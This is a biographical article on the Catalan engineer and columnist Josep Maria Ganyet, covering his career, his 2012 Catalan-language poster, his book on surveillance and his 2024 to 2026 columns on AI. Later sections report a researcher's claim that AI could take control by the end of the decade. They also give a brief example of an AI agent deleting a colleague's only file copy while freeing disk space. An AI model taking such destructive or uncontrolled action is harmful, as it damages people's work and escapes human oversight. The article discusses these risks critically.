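# Josep Maria Ganyet: Catalan computer engineer, digital entrepreneur and technology commentator

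## From computer science to a Barcelona digital agency

Josep Maria Ganyet i Cirera (born 1965) is a Catalan computer engineer. He directs Mortensen, a digital communication agency in Barcelona, and teaches at the city's Pompeu Fabra University. He writes about technology for newspapers, including the online business paper VIA Empresa, and comments on it on radio and television. He also created the 2012 "Keep Calm and Speak Catalan" poster. *I trust a lot in European values, I trust little in Spain*, a Catalonia Today interview about his 2023 book on surveillance, describes him as one of the victims of Catalangate, the phone-spying affair that researchers at Citizen Lab exposed. Ganyet told the interviewer that somebody had tried to get into his phone and that he did not know whether they had succeeded.

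Before most of this he had spent years on less visible work, designing screens and websites that people could use.

### Studies and first employers

Ganyet graduated in computer engineering from the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 1988, according to The New Barcelona Post's *Josep Maria Ganyet*, a short author biography. *Articulistes* (2022), the contributor notes of the Catalan popular-culture magazine *Canemàs*, lists his specialities as digital imaging and artificial intelligence. Much of the AI of that period consisted of writing experts' knowledge as rules that a program could apply, and common sense was notoriously hard to write down. Thirty years later, Ganyet was still discussing this difficulty at a business breakfast on robots and social division. According to VIA Empresa's *We still don't know how to digitise common sense* (2018), he argued that people do not know what common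 sense is, and do not know themselves well enough to pass it on to a computer.

Ganyet was probably born in Vic, the capital of the county of Osona. Both *Canemàs* and The New Barcelona Post give Vic as his birthplace, while other biographical notes give Tàrrega, in the county of Urgell. Catalonia Today describes him as coming from Osona, which fits Vic, though he could come from Osona without having been born there. The note in *Canemàs* is stronger evidence because contributors to such magazines usually supply or approve their own notes, and nothing comparable supports Tàrrega.

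Ganyet began his career at IBM and Deutsche Bank, working on human-computer interaction, the study and design of how people use computers. Much of that work aims to improve usability, meaning how easily and accurately people can do what they want with a product such as a website.

For example, suppose a clinic puts an appointment booking form on its website. The programmer has checked that submitting the completed form saves the booking in the database. A usability tester then asks ten patients, one at a time, to book a visit for the following Tuesday, and watches in silence. Four give up at the date box, even though the form works as specified. The box accepts only numbers separated by slashes, and when the patients type "12 May", a red "invalid entry" message appears without explaining what to change. The designer replaces the box with a calendar and repeats the test with new people, measuring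 how many finish, how long they take and how many mistakes they make.

According to Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers*, a directory for conference organisers, Ganyet worked for IBM in Barcelona and in Raleigh, North Carolina, and for Deutsche Bank in Frankfurt. The profile also lists six languages and work experience in Britain. Neither it nor the other biographies give years for the IBM and Deutsche Bank jobs, so his early career has only an approximate order and hardly any dates.

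### First companies and a knight in America

In 1994, one of the few firm dates available, Ganyet founded his first internet company, Ars Virtualis. Netscape released its first browser that same year, and most businesses had no website. He also worked on online advertising at El Sindicato, an agency that later became part of the Havas advertising group, and created a site called Hoymesiento.com (Spanish for "today I feel"). The New Barcelona Post lists another start-up, Soundkik, alongside his present agency as a venture he took part in. Eventible mentions, without naming them, several web design and online communication start-ups and one devoted to archaeology. It is hard to establish how any of these ventures fared.

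Ganyet wrote his first blog in old Catalan, in the person of a medieval knight who has adventures in the United States. Barcelona Metròpolis, the city's magazine, describes the knight as his alter ego and dates the blog to 1988. That date cannot be right, because Tim Berners-Lee did not propose the World Wide Web until March 1989 and the public had no access to it before 1991. Eventible gives 1998, which is possible, and a one-digit error would explain the difference. A blog was still unusual in 1998, when the word "weblog" was about a year old and free services that let people publish a blog without building the pages themselves had barely begun to appear.

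If the knight's travels matched Ganyet's own, the blog would also place Ganyet in the United States in the late 1990s, perhaps during the job in Raleigh. Some of his work for IBM would then have come after Ars Virtualis, and the short biographies would be oversimplifying when they put the large companies first and his own later. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the dates.

His other American connection was Gotomedia, the San Francisco firm of the designer Kelly Goto, where he worked as a consultant. Goto specialises in what she calls design ethnography, which Rosenfeld Media's *Kelly Goto* explains as understanding how real people fit products and services into their daily lives. Her firm combines this research with design for clients that have included Netflix, Sony and the Mayo Clinic. The approach is broader than the booking-form test, in which a tester watches someone attempt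 a chosen task. An ethnographer studies what people do when nobody has set them a task, including whether they would visit a clinic's website at all or simply phone. By 2018 VIA Empresa was describing Ganyet as a "digital ethnographer", a label that may well owe something to Goto.

### The textbook, AIPO and the Internet Society

Ganyet also wrote a textbook on human-computer interaction for the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), which teaches online. His biographies disagree about its title and year. Barcelona Metròpolis lists *Interacció persona-ordinador* ("Person-Computer Interaction"), published in 2000, while The New Barcelona Post lists *Human Interaction with Computers*, published in 1998. A Spanish version of the second title, *Interacción humana con los ordenadores*, also circulates with the 1998 date. These could be two editions of one book, a Catalan and a Spanish version, or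 two separate sets of course materials. The discrepancy is unresolved, but the biographies seem to agree that he wrote a text on the subject for the UOC around the end of the 1990s.

A third book, *La interacción persona-ordenador* (Abascal, Aedo et al., 2001), adds to the confusion because its title is almost identical to the one in the Barcelona magazine. Jesús Lorés of the University of Lleida edited this Spanish university textbook, and Ganyet is not among its ten authors.

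The university's later materials give a fair idea of what such a course taught, though not of Ganyet's own chapters. *Elements de la IPO*, a UOC teaching text (IPO is the Catalan abbreviation for human-computer interaction), divides the field into technology, people and design. People are far more complex and unpredictable than machines, so psychology provides models, drawn from observation, of how they direct their attention, learn and make decisions. Designers use that knowledge to make products comfortable and easy to use. In the booking form, those models would predict that patients write a date the way they say it, and the designer would supply the calendar. The university's current course, described in UOC's *Assignatura d'Interacció persona ordinador*, starts from much the same premise, that a product must now be simple for its intended users as well as carry out its tasks.

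The 2001 textbook came out of the Asociación de Interacción Persona-Ordenador (AIPO), which Ganyet helped to found. AIPO brings together people in Spain who work on human-computer interaction, and one of its early projects concerned teaching. *Un corpus docente virtual, común y ubicuo en Interacción Persona-Ordenador* (Lorés, Abascal et al., 2001) describes a plan for lecturers from different universities to write common teaching material and use the web to edit and share it. All nine people who signed that article also co-wrote the book. As a founding member of AIPO, Ganyet was involved early in organising the discipline in Spain, but others wrote the common text.

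He also belongs to the Internet Society, an international non-profit founded in 1992 that campaigns for an open internet and supports the engineers who write its technical standards.

### Mortensen

Ganyet co-founded Mortensen and is its chief executive. The agency also trades under its web addresses, Mortensen.co and Mortensen.cat. It probably started in 2006. *Mortensen B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*, a directory entry, gives that year, but its text appears to be a very poor translation of the agency's own description ("It will be new to 2006").

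Mortensen says it aims to simplify access to information, and that it adds value for clients by removing complexity. Its services are usability, experience design and information architecture, which means arranging and labelling a site's contents so that visitors can find them. It builds on open standards, which are published technical rules that any company may use, so that a client's website does not depend on one supplier's private format. The agency's description of itself is advertising, but the work is recognisably what Ganyet had done at IBM and Gotomedia, now offered to Catalan companies and institutions.

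Ganyet runs the business with at least one other partner, Quico Domingo. According to *Articulistes*, Domingo was born in Lleida in 1981 and had previously been head of systems at the newspaper *Avui* and founded a mobile app development company. Like Ganyet, he teaches and also writes about technology for VIA Empresa. The biographies that call Ganyet a co-founder do not name the others, so it is unclear whether Domingo was one of them.

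The directory lists eighteen customers, including the business association Barcelona Tech City, the Barcelona digital arts centre IDEAL and the Assemblea Nacional Catalana, a civic organisation that campaigns for Catalan independence. Two entries look like particular projects. One is "VilaWeb 25", presumably for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Catalan news site VilaWeb, and the other is a "Knowledge Center" for HP's Latex printers. The directory gives only names and logos, so readers mostly have to infer what Mortensen built for each customer.

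Mortensen worked with the company Layers of Reality and the Catalan government's Department of Culture to develop an audioguide for *Els ulls de la història* ("The Eyes of History"), a programme that presents Catalan heritage digitally. The guide is a web app that visitors can open in their phone's browser without installing anything. It includes audiovisual material, interactive maps, and 360-degree and 3D tours. Versions for the rock art centre at Cogul and the charterhouse of Escaladei came first. The Romanesque Centre of Vall de Boí received its version in 2025, 900 years after the consecration of the valley's churches. Versions for Miravet Castle and the monastery of Sant Pere de Rodes were to follow.

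The account comes from *Quico Domingo drives the digitalisation of cultural heritage from his studio, Mortensen* (2025), a news item by ESDESIGN, the design school where Domingo teaches. The school calls the guide accessible and intuitive but gives no visitor numbers or test results. A usability test would show whether it is. The school credits the work to Domingo and does not mention Ganyet, whose part in the project remains unknown.

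### Teaching, and a view of the internet in 2011

Ganyet also teaches new media in the Audiovisual Communication degree at Pompeu Fabra University. He held the post by 2022, when *Canemàs* published its notes, and Barcelona Metròpolis still listed it in November 2024. None of the biographies include the year he started.

On 28 January 2011, before Ganyet became widely known, VilaWeb (apparently not yet a client) published an interview with him. The headline quoted him as saying that the great social network is the internet, because people make it. Facebook and Twitter were then growing fast, and "social network" had come to mean companies like these. Ganyet seems to have meant that the internet was already social because people wrote on it and linked to one another, and that the new services were only places within it. He could speak from experience, having published a knight's diary in old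 Catalan.

He later qualified this hopeful view. Speaking to Catalonia Today about the 2023 book, he still described online tools as the most open and participatory that people have ever had. But by then he also thought they could destroy democracy, because social media companies had found that polarising material gets more clicks than material people like.

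## The "Keep Calm and Speak Catalan" poster and his work in the media, 2012 to 2024

Ganyet reached his largest audience through the open internet, less than two years after praising it to VilaWeb. On 4 December 2012 he was on the train to work, listening to the radio and reading Twitter. Both were full of talk about a school reform that José Ignacio Wert, the Spanish education minister, had just presented. Ganyet adapted the British wartime slogan "Keep Calm and Carry On" and tweeted, in English, "Keep Calm and Speak Catalan". He tells the story in a chapter of Liz Castro's *What's up with Catalonia?* (2013), an essay collection that largely makes the case for independence to foreign readers.

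### Linguistic immersion

The quarrel was about linguistic immersion, the system under which Catalan schools teach most subjects in Catalan to all children, whatever they speak at home. A six-year-old from a Spanish-speaking family in a Barcelona suburb, for example, learns arithmetic in Catalan alongside classmates who speak it at home. The child has separate Spanish lessons and also hears Spanish at home and on television. Schools teach mostly in Catalan because it is the weaker language outside school, and they aim for every pupil to finish with a good command of both.

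Pere Mayans, the Catalan government official in charge of immersion, recounts the policy's history in Castro's collection. After the Franco dictatorship, Catalan returned to schools as a compulsory subject, taught three hours a week. In 1983 the Catalan parliament made it the main teaching language, by 132 votes out of 135. Parents could still ask for their child's first schooling to be in Spanish, but schools had to keep children from both language groups together. By 1992–93, 63% of nursery and primary schools taught in Catalan. Immigration then strained the system, as the number of foreign pupils rose from about 25,000 in 2000–01 to about 156,000 in 2009–10. The government opened a thousand "welcome" classrooms to teach the newcomers Catalan.

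The legal trouble began in 2010, when Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that Catalan could not be the only language of instruction. Mayans reports that the court expected schools to move towards teaching equally in Catalan and Spanish where Catalan had recovered enough.

### What Wert proposed

Wert's draft told the regional authorities to set a "reasonable" division of teaching hours between Catalan and Spanish. They could favour Catalan as long as they did not exclude Spanish. Until they did so, parents could choose the language of instruction. If no state-funded school in their town taught in that language, they could send their child to a private one at the Catalan government's expense.

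The draft also put Catalan in a third class of school subjects, below Spanish and foreign languages, although Mayans thought protests had already made the minister retreat on this. Govan (2012) reported in The Telegraph that Catalans were warning of a return to the Franco era.

Supporters of the reform argued that because the Spanish constitution gives every citizen the right to use Spanish, parents in Barcelona should be able to have their children taught in it. An opinion piece on the website Iberosphere (2012) attacked the Catalan politicians who were calling for disobedience, including former Catalan president Jordi Pujol, and described civil disobedience against constitutional rights as a novelty. The writer also found it odd to claim that bilingual education would eliminate one of the two languages, and suggested that if this was true, it might be better to scrap the system than to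 silence people.

Defenders of immersion mostly responded by pointing to pupils' results. Mayans cites a 2010 evaluation by Spain's education ministry, in which Catalan pupils' Spanish matched the national average and was better than in some regions where pupils study only in Spanish. This is good evidence that immersion does not generally harm children's Spanish, but it does not settle whether parents should have a choice.

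There was little sign that many families wanted a class taught in Spanish. *'Keep Calm and Speak Catalan', a poster of passive resistance* (Roig Medina and Ros, 2013) reports that only 12 of the 50,000 families enrolling children for 2012–13 asked for schooling in Spanish. But the system offered those families individual attention for the child, and more might have asked if it had offered a whole class taught in Spanish.

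### Ganyet's reasons

Ganyet also relied on the test results, and asked why anyone would change a model that had worked for thirty years. Much of his chapter is about his schooling. He spent his childhood in Tàrrega, which probably explains why some biographies say he was born there. His class of forty had one Spanish speaker, and everybody spoke Spanish to that classmate. The schoolbooks were in Spanish too, and one had a map that showed Catalan, Basque and Galician as dialects of Spanish. Ganyet's parents had never learned to write Catalan at school, so they wrote their love letters in Spanish instead of their own language.

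Wert, the minister, blamed the growth of the independence movement on thirty years of slanted history teaching and, in Ganyet's account, told Congress that he intended to "hispanicize" Catalan schoolchildren. Ganyet rejected the diagnosis but agreed that the language of a lesson affects how pupils see the world. He wrote that Spain's history is not the same in Catalan, English and Spanish. He conceded more here than he seems to have noticed. If the teaching language is never neutral, good marks in Spanish cannot fully answer Wert, and the two governments were partly competing over how children would see their country.

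He was more convincing on why the slogan spread. He argued that "Speak French" or "Speak Spanish" would have failed because telling people to use a dominant language sounds like an order from above. He recalled an old French campaign against regional languages that told people to be clean and speak French. With "Speak Catalan", he was only asking his readers to keep doing what they already did.

### From tweet to poster

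Ganyet looked up the history of the British design only after he sent the tweet. It was the third in a series of morale posters by the Ministry of Information, which printed about 2.5 million copies in 1939 and kept them in reserve for an invasion that never came. The ministry destroyed nearly all of them. In 2000 the owners of a second-hand bookshop in Northumberland found a copy in a box of old books and began reproducing it. Ganyet kept the layout and replaced the last two words.

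The slogan spread from Twitter to blogs, newspapers and radio, and then to physical objects. The Catalan brewer Moritz used it on a poster, and the shoe brand Munich put it on trainers. Ganyet counted almost a million Google results for the slogan at its peak.

It also reached the Spanish Congress during a debate on the bill. Roig Medina and Ros say three deputies of Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya (ERC), a left-wing party that favours independence, displayed the poster there three days later. Ganyet says two ERC deputies showed it to Wert a week after the tweet. Both dates could be right if the journalists were counting from the finished poster. Three days after the tweet was a Friday between two public holidays, an unlikely day for a debate. The number of deputies is unresolved, though ERC had only three in that Congress. In the same session, a deputy from another Catalan party, Unió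 Democràtica, ended his speech to the minister with the slogan.

Ganyet told Roig Medina and Ros that this closed a circle, because the British poster had gone from parliament to the people and his had gone from the people to parliament. His comparison simplifies the history, since a ministry produced the British poster and the wartime public hardly saw it.

Within days Ganyet and his agency Mortensen had registered the image rights and opened an online shop. Anyone could download the poster free as a PDF, and the shop sold T-shirts, towels, cups and badges. The shop gave 15% of the profits to Som Escola ("We Are School"), a group that defends the Catalan school model. Ganyet said he was not trying to get rich and hoped the poster would become a lasting icon of Catalan culture.

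### What became of the law

Despite the poster, the Spanish parliament passed the bill in November 2013 as the Organic Law for the Improvement of Educational Quality, usually called the LOMCE. The final text kept the subsidy for private schooling in Spanish and let the state recover the money from the regional government. The Constitutional Court annulled that arrangement in 2018 because it encroached on regional powers, and a left-wing majority in parliament replaced the whole law at the end of 2020.

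Catalan immersion outlasted the LOMCE, but the dispute continued in the courts. In December 2020 Catalonia's high court ordered schools to give at least a quarter of their teaching in Spanish. The Catalan parliament responded in 2022 with a law that rejected fixed percentages. Ganyet had ended his chapter hoping that a slogan like his would soon attract no attention.

### Press, radio and television

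Ganyet was already a broadcaster when the poster appeared. The contributor's note in Castro's book, from early 2013, mentions his work on the Catalan radio station RAC1. An undated biography in The New Barcelona Post identifies the programme as the morning show *El món a RAC1* and also lists the newspaper La Vanguardia and the city channel Barcelona TV. The channel was renamed betevé in 2017, so his work there probably began before that.

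His VIA Empresa column was running by October 2015, already under the byline "digital ethnographer". In November 2024, Barcelona Metròpolis listed him as a collaborator of the Catalan public channel TV3 and a contributor to La Vanguardia, VIA Empresa, the children's magazine *Cavall Fort* and the history magazine *Sàpiens*. The list omits RAC1 and Barcelona TV, which are best treated as past roles, though a short biography can leave out a current job. Only the VIA Empresa column is certain to have continued into 2026.

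Ganyet's early columns are lighter than his later work. *Votes, taxis and Twitter* (2015) appeared five days after a Catalan election. In it, he describes following the results on Twitter with some friends, a group that grew to two or three thousand and included relatives, acquaintances and bots. Television showed the seat counts and pie charts while people gathered online, as they also did for Eurovision and Barça matches. He argues that social media had made watching television a shared activity again. He had come up with the poster in much the same way, with the radio on and Twitter open.

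Ganyet's *'Cuéntame' against 'Black Mirror'* (2017) compares two television series. *Cuéntame* is a long-running drama on Spanish public television about a family living through the end of the dictatorship and the years after it. Ganyet had little interest in hearing, in Spanish, about a past he had lived through himself. He argues that to relive the past is to create it, and that the series kept the good memories and lost the rest, as former conscripts do when they talk about military service. He had earlier made the same complaint about the school textbook. He had watched *Black Mirror*, the British series about technology going wrong, which was closer to the subject of his next book.

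### *La democràcia mor al núvol*

La Magrana published *La democràcia mor al núvol* ("Democracy Dies in the Cloud") in 2023. The title adapts The Washington Post's slogan, "Democracy dies in darkness". Catalonia Today connects the phrase with the paper's Watergate reporting, although the Post only adopted it as a slogan in 2017.

According to the interview, the book argues that large technology companies make money by recording what people do online, a business known as surveillance capitalism. It also argues that security agencies have taken advantage of this to build a permanent record of citizens' activity, which damages democracy unless regulation protects individual rights.

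Ganyet starts with the word "cloud", which suggests something weightless that belongs to nobody. The cloud is actually a set of concrete buildings full of machines, all owned by someone, and he calls it "someone else's computer". A person who stores photographs there shares custody of them with Google or Apple. The company also holds metadata about when and how the person used the service. He does not regard this as theft. Maps and video cost a great deal to provide, and users give their data in exchange, under conditions that they neither read nor could understand.

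He then says that Google found it could predict what people would click on next, and that Facebook later found it could change what they did. His example is an experiment published in 2014. He says it involved 6,400 users, that Facebook showed good news to one group and bad news to another, and that each group's own posts took on the mood of the news it had seen.

The real experiment was about a hundred times larger, and its result was much weaker. For a week in 2012, Adam Kramer and two colleagues adjusted the feeds of 689,003 people, hiding some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy ones from another. In the users' own posts, at most about one word in a thousand changed. The study shows that a platform can affect its users' mood without telling them, but it gives little support to Ganyet's larger claim, also made in the interview, that this kind of contagion helps to explain Donald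 Trump's election and the spread of flat-earth beliefs.

His account of polarisation does not depend on that experiment. Committed partisans click on posts from their own side, and on the other side's posts to criticise or mock them. A network that earns money from attention therefore has a reason to promote both extremes. Ganyet divides the blame among Silicon Valley, states that spy on dissent, and users themselves, whom he describes as a family of Big Brothers watching one another.

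The book also compares Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg with the American magnates of the nineteenth century. Railway owners ran their lines across Native American land as though it belonged to nobody, and Ganyet thinks technology companies have done the same with data in the common space of the internet. He told the interviewer that he would share data for the common good as willingly as he gives blood, but he objects when a company collects faces to help friends find each other and then offers them for military use.

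Catalangate gave Ganyet a personal stake in the subject. Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate* (2022) identified at least 65 people targeted with commercial spyware, nearly all with Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group says it sells only to governments. Ganyet was unsure whether the attempts on his phone had succeeded, but the report lists three confirmed infections, on or around 23 October 2019, 8 January 2020 and 2 March 2020. Amnesty International's security lab independently confirmed four of the report's cases, not including his. *The Pegasus Spyware Scandal* (Olivas Osuna, 2023) disputes the investigation. Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence of a link to the Spanish authorities but did not conclusively attribute the spying to them.

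The affair only partly fits the book's argument. Pegasus breaks into a phone directly and does not need the records that Google or Facebook keep. Some of the Catalan victims first learned of the spying when WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, detected the attack and warned them. But one victim received a fake boarding pass for a flight he had booked, so the sender may have had access to an airline's records. That would be much closer to what Ganyet fears, a state using data that people gave to a company for another purpose.

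## His columns on artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the year after his book on surveillance came out, Ganyet profiled Randi Williams, a robotics researcher with a doctorate from MIT's Media Lab who teaches children about AI. The profile, *You too can be Randi Williams*, in Barcelona Metròpolis, is so admiring that it is hard to separate his views from hers. Both hold that technology should help people to be human, and that something has gone wrong when it doesn't. A robot that helps an elderly person put on slippers, for example, has to judge whether this is a good moment and whether the person minds others watching, as well as work quickly. Ethics therefore belongs in every stage of the design. The profile accuses big technology firms of "ethics washing", which means adding ethics at the end to polish their image.

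Williams also argues that the field went wrong at its start in 1956 by giving the name "artificial intelligence" to a mixture of mathematical processes. She does not count it as intelligence when programs produce text and images that only people could once make. She points out that termites build ventilated mounds that look like an architect's work, and people do not call termites intelligent. The comparison is a little unfair, because a termite colony builds one kind of thing, while a language model (a program that is trained on text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word) can produce a contract or a sonnet on request. Ganyet also dislikes the name, and was still writing of "misnamed" AI in 2026.

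In January 2025, the magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis* published Ganyet's review of *Nexus*, a book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Ganyet praises Harari's idea that systems of government are networks for exchanging information. He says he read Harari's *Sapiens* before it became a worldwide success, and concedes that this may sound like boasting.

On 26 December 2024 Ganyet published a VIA Empresa column called "La tecnoreligió de la IA" ("The Techno-Religion of AI"). Techno-religion is his term for treating AI as a faith, with prophets, an apocalypse and rival sects. The image recurs in his later writing on AI, including in September 2026, when a young researcher's resignation made headlines around the world.

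### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said they were racing towards a self-improving superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He wrote that it could arrive the following year and that AI could take control by the end of the decade. Parolari (2026), in *Podría matarnos a todos antes de que termine la década*, described the fear as being that the race was moving too fast for anyone to stop it.

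Ganyet answered nine days later in *Contra l'apocalipsi* ("Against the Apocalypse", 2026). He begins by agreeing that we will all die, but writes that the hard part is predicting when and how. Coxon's thread had drawn 153 million views in 36 hours, but Ganyet thought its claim was too big to rest on views and a thread without data. He cites the astronomer Carl Sagan, who discussed belief in visitors from space in the television series *Cosmos*. Sagan said that a plausible story or a couple of witnesses count for little, and that large claims need strong evidence that sceptics have examined.

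Ganyet also concedes that Coxon left two months before he would have gained full ownership of his package of shares. This makes it hard to suspect Coxon of speaking out for money and is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the date.

### Prophets and sects

Coxon is only a minor prophet in the religion Ganyet describes. Its four horsemen of the apocalypse are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who in his view has done the most to earn the title. Ganyet divides the faithful into effective altruists, who fear that advanced AI will overtake humanity and pay for research to make it safe, and effective accelerationists, who celebrate the prospect of being overtaken. The accelerationists' Holy Trinity consists of the investors Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and David Sacks, whom he calls Donald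 Trump's AI and cryptocurrency tsar, and they treat Altman as a saint.

This is a caricature of both movements. Effective altruism began as an attempt to work out which charities do the most good, and much of its money still goes to things like mosquito nets. Its largest funder also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the movement helped to fund one of Ganyet's horsemen. His description of the accelerationists fits the movement's founders, who professed no special loyalty to biological life, but not Andreessen, who argued in a 2023 essay that AI will not kill anyone because it is not alive and wants nothing. Andreessen, a member of Ganyet's Holy Trinity, also used Ganyet's central image in that essay when he compared people who fear AI to the apocalyptic cults of the past.

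Lacort (2026), in *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, describes three groups. Ganyet leaves out the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, where much of the early worry about superintelligence took shape. Lacort adds that the dispute has moved from internet forums to the US congressional elections, where the sides are spending tens of millions. Sects with budgets like these are also political lobbies, and treating them only as believers overlooks what they want from governments.

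The religious comparison accurately describes how people in the industry talk, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. The first atomic bomb, for example, worked in a test that Robert Oppenheimer had given the religious name Trinity.

### The race and the research field

Ganyet says he is criticising a commercial arms race, which he calls the child of capitalism and imperialism. He considers it unrelated to AI research, which he sees as multidisciplinary and humanist by definition. He can therefore attack Altman and still admire Williams.

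AI research is hard to separate so sharply from commercial and military interests. The Pentagon's research agency was paying for AI work at MIT in the 1960s. Hassabis, one of the horsemen, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which his team built at Google. Coxon was a researcher too. Ganyet would have a stronger case if he said that commercial and military money has distorted the field.

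### Why build it, and why announce it?

The horsemen tell the public every so often that their work could bring paradise or destroy everyone, and they carry on at full speed. Ganyet asks them why they do the work if there is a real chance of destruction, and why they warn of it if there isn't.

Other writers were asking similar questions that week. In *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*, Goldberg (2026) also used religious language and contrasted warnings about AI with the faith of the technology magnates.

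The companies reply to the first question that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" that careful developers at the front are better than careless ones. Suppose a company thinks the chance of disaster is 10% if it leaves the work to its rivals, but 8% if it joins in and shows how to build AI safely. It can then fear the technology and build it without contradicting itself. But if its arrival makes the rivals hurry, the chance may rise to 12%.

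Nobody can measure these numbers, and the companies that estimate them profit from one of the answers. The history is not encouraging either. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they distrusted Google with the technology. Several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started another company in 2023. Each newcomer had a reason to think it would be more responsible than the others, and more companies are now competing. So the reply answers Ganyet's charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that the bet is good.

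A company that sincerely believes it cannot stop alone ought to want a rule that stops everybody. Arjona (2026) reports in *El pacto de Moloch* that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence because the people building it cannot stop on their own. This also suggests an answer to Ganyet's second question. Executives who want governments to restrain their competitors have to explain the danger. They may also have a less noble motive, since saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful and therefore worth investing in.

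### What counts as evidence

Coxon's thread made several claims, and they do not all need the same support. Sagan was talking about visitors from space. An employee describing his own workplace is a more ordinary witness, who can see for himself whether the company behaves responsibly. His word is some evidence of that, though a reader would still want examples.

Coxon forecasts a self-improving superintelligence within a year and a takeover by the end of the decade. Three years of pretraining research may have given him a good idea of how fast models improve, but other people can check his dates only if he shows how he reached them. Ganyet was right to ask for more on the timetable, but he was too quick if he meant to dismiss the complaint about the companies' conduct too.

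The day before Ganyet's column, *Regular la IA, una utopia?* (Ortega, 2026) reported the view of Aleix Valls, founder of the company We Artificial, that AI has no will of its own. That may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because a program can do damage without a will. If somebody tells it to free up disk space, for example, it may delete the only copy of a colleague's work.

Sagan sometimes acted before he had proof. In 1983 he and four colleagues used computer models to warn that smoke from burning cities could chill the planet after a nuclear war, and he campaigned on the basis of that forecast, which only a nuclear war could have tested directly. Ganyet's dilemma depends on a similar standard, because he asks why anyone would build AI if the chance of destruction is more than negligible. It takes less evidence to show that such a chance exists than to show that the disaster is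 coming.

### Is a language model the same as a social feed?

In a column for VIA Empresa, Ganyet writes that the machine bringing us the apocalypse is the same one we are supposed to fear. He says that a feed that chooses what we see and a model that chooses the next word do "exactly the same operation".

Suppose a social network has three posts to show a user called Marta. It scores each by the chance that she will click on it: 0.30 for an argument about a referee, 0.12 for her cousin's holiday and 0.04 for a notice from the town council. The post about the referee goes to the top. Now suppose a language model is given the words "The doctor opened the" and scores some possible continuations: 0.50 for "door", 0.20 for "file" and 0.10 for "window". It will probably choose "door", though most systems include some randomness. Ganyet is right insofar as both programs have learned from past data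 to score a list of options, and both pick from that list.

Unlike the feed, the model then adds "door" to the sentence and scores the continuations of "The doctor opened the door", so its own output becomes part of its input. After several hundred rounds it has written a new page, while the feed has only put other people's posts in order. The feed's output also affects tomorrow's scores, but only through Marta's clicks.

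A model can also write commands. If it writes one to list the files on a computer and other software runs it, the model receives the list as new text. The model can then write a command to copy or delete one of the files. AI agents work this way. A program that only ranks posts cannot do that, so "exactly" is wrong.

Even if the two operations were identical, that would not be very reassuring, since Ganyet argued in his 2023 book that feeds were damaging democracy. Harari draws a darker lesson from a similar comparison. In *Nexus* he presents Facebook's feed, which spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, as an early case of a computer making decisions with terrible consequences.

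### The White House's "Super Intelligence"

Two weeks later Ganyet had a new text to make fun of. On Tuesday 29 September the White House published an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and the US administration replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the word famous in a 2014 book. Ganyet (2026), in *Ho ha escrit una IA o una EN?*, points out that Bostrom's superintelligence is a hypothesis and a threat, an intelligence that surpasses us and that we may be unable to control. The administration was now using the name for technology that already exists. (The column's title asks whether an AI or an "EN" wrote the order. The letters probably stand for *estupidesa natural*, natural stupidity.)

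Ganyet admits that he had Claude read the order before he read it himself, which he says everyone now does with any text longer than four lines. He asked it for a detailed, reasoned analysis of whether a language model could have written the order.

The order shows many signs of having been written by a large language model (LLM). It opens with a worn phrase about America leading a new technological revolution, then announces "not simply" artificial intelligence but a new era. It groups things in threes. It says superintelligence will "amplify" human ingenuity and "unlock" creativity, verbs Ganyet considers part of a language he calls *elaelaemaesca*, after the Catalan names of the letters LLM. But he notes that models learned this vocabulary from millions of corporate presentations, so the author could equally be a business-school intern. He adds that if a student handed in such a paragraph,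 he would call them to his office.

Claude also estimated that about 70% of the order was legal template, including the opening formula and the general provisions at the end. Ganyet describes whoever wrote that template decades ago as a human doing a machine's job. He thinks an automatic detector would wrongly flag it as machine-written, because language models were trained partly on documents like these. He reached no clear verdict on the style.

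His caution is sensible. In 2023 AI detectors labelled the US Constitution as machine-written, for much the same reason. His own test was not strong either, since he asked whether a model *could* have written the text, and a model could have written almost any official document. Comparing the order with earlier ones would at least have separated the template from the new sentences, which are the only ones that could contain evidence. With a student, Ganyet can use a better method, which is to ask what the paragraph means.

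### AI in the classroom

His September 2026 column on schools, *Parlem d'IA a l'aula, però sobretot, parlem*, starts from a 6,000-word essay by Bill Gates. Gates proposes keeping some work for people even when machines can do it, much as a country keeps roads out of a nature reserve. He calls this work "Human Reserved", and it includes childcare, education and health. Ganyet likes the idea but not the term, because reservations have not gone very well for Native Americans.

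Ganyet cites research on speech to show what children might lose with machine teachers. In 1995 Betty Hart and Todd Risley of the University of Kansas published a study of 42 families, recorded for an hour a month over two and a half years. By the age of four, a child of professional parents had heard about 45 million words and a child in a family on welfare about 13 million. The children who heard more words also did better on tests of development. Ganyet concludes that cognitive development follows from words, and that parents who want an Einstein or a Mozart should talk to their child.

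The study does not support all of that. The totals are projections from the recorded hours, only six of the families were on welfare, and the children's circumstances differed in many ways besides talk. A 2019 replication attempt did not find the gap.

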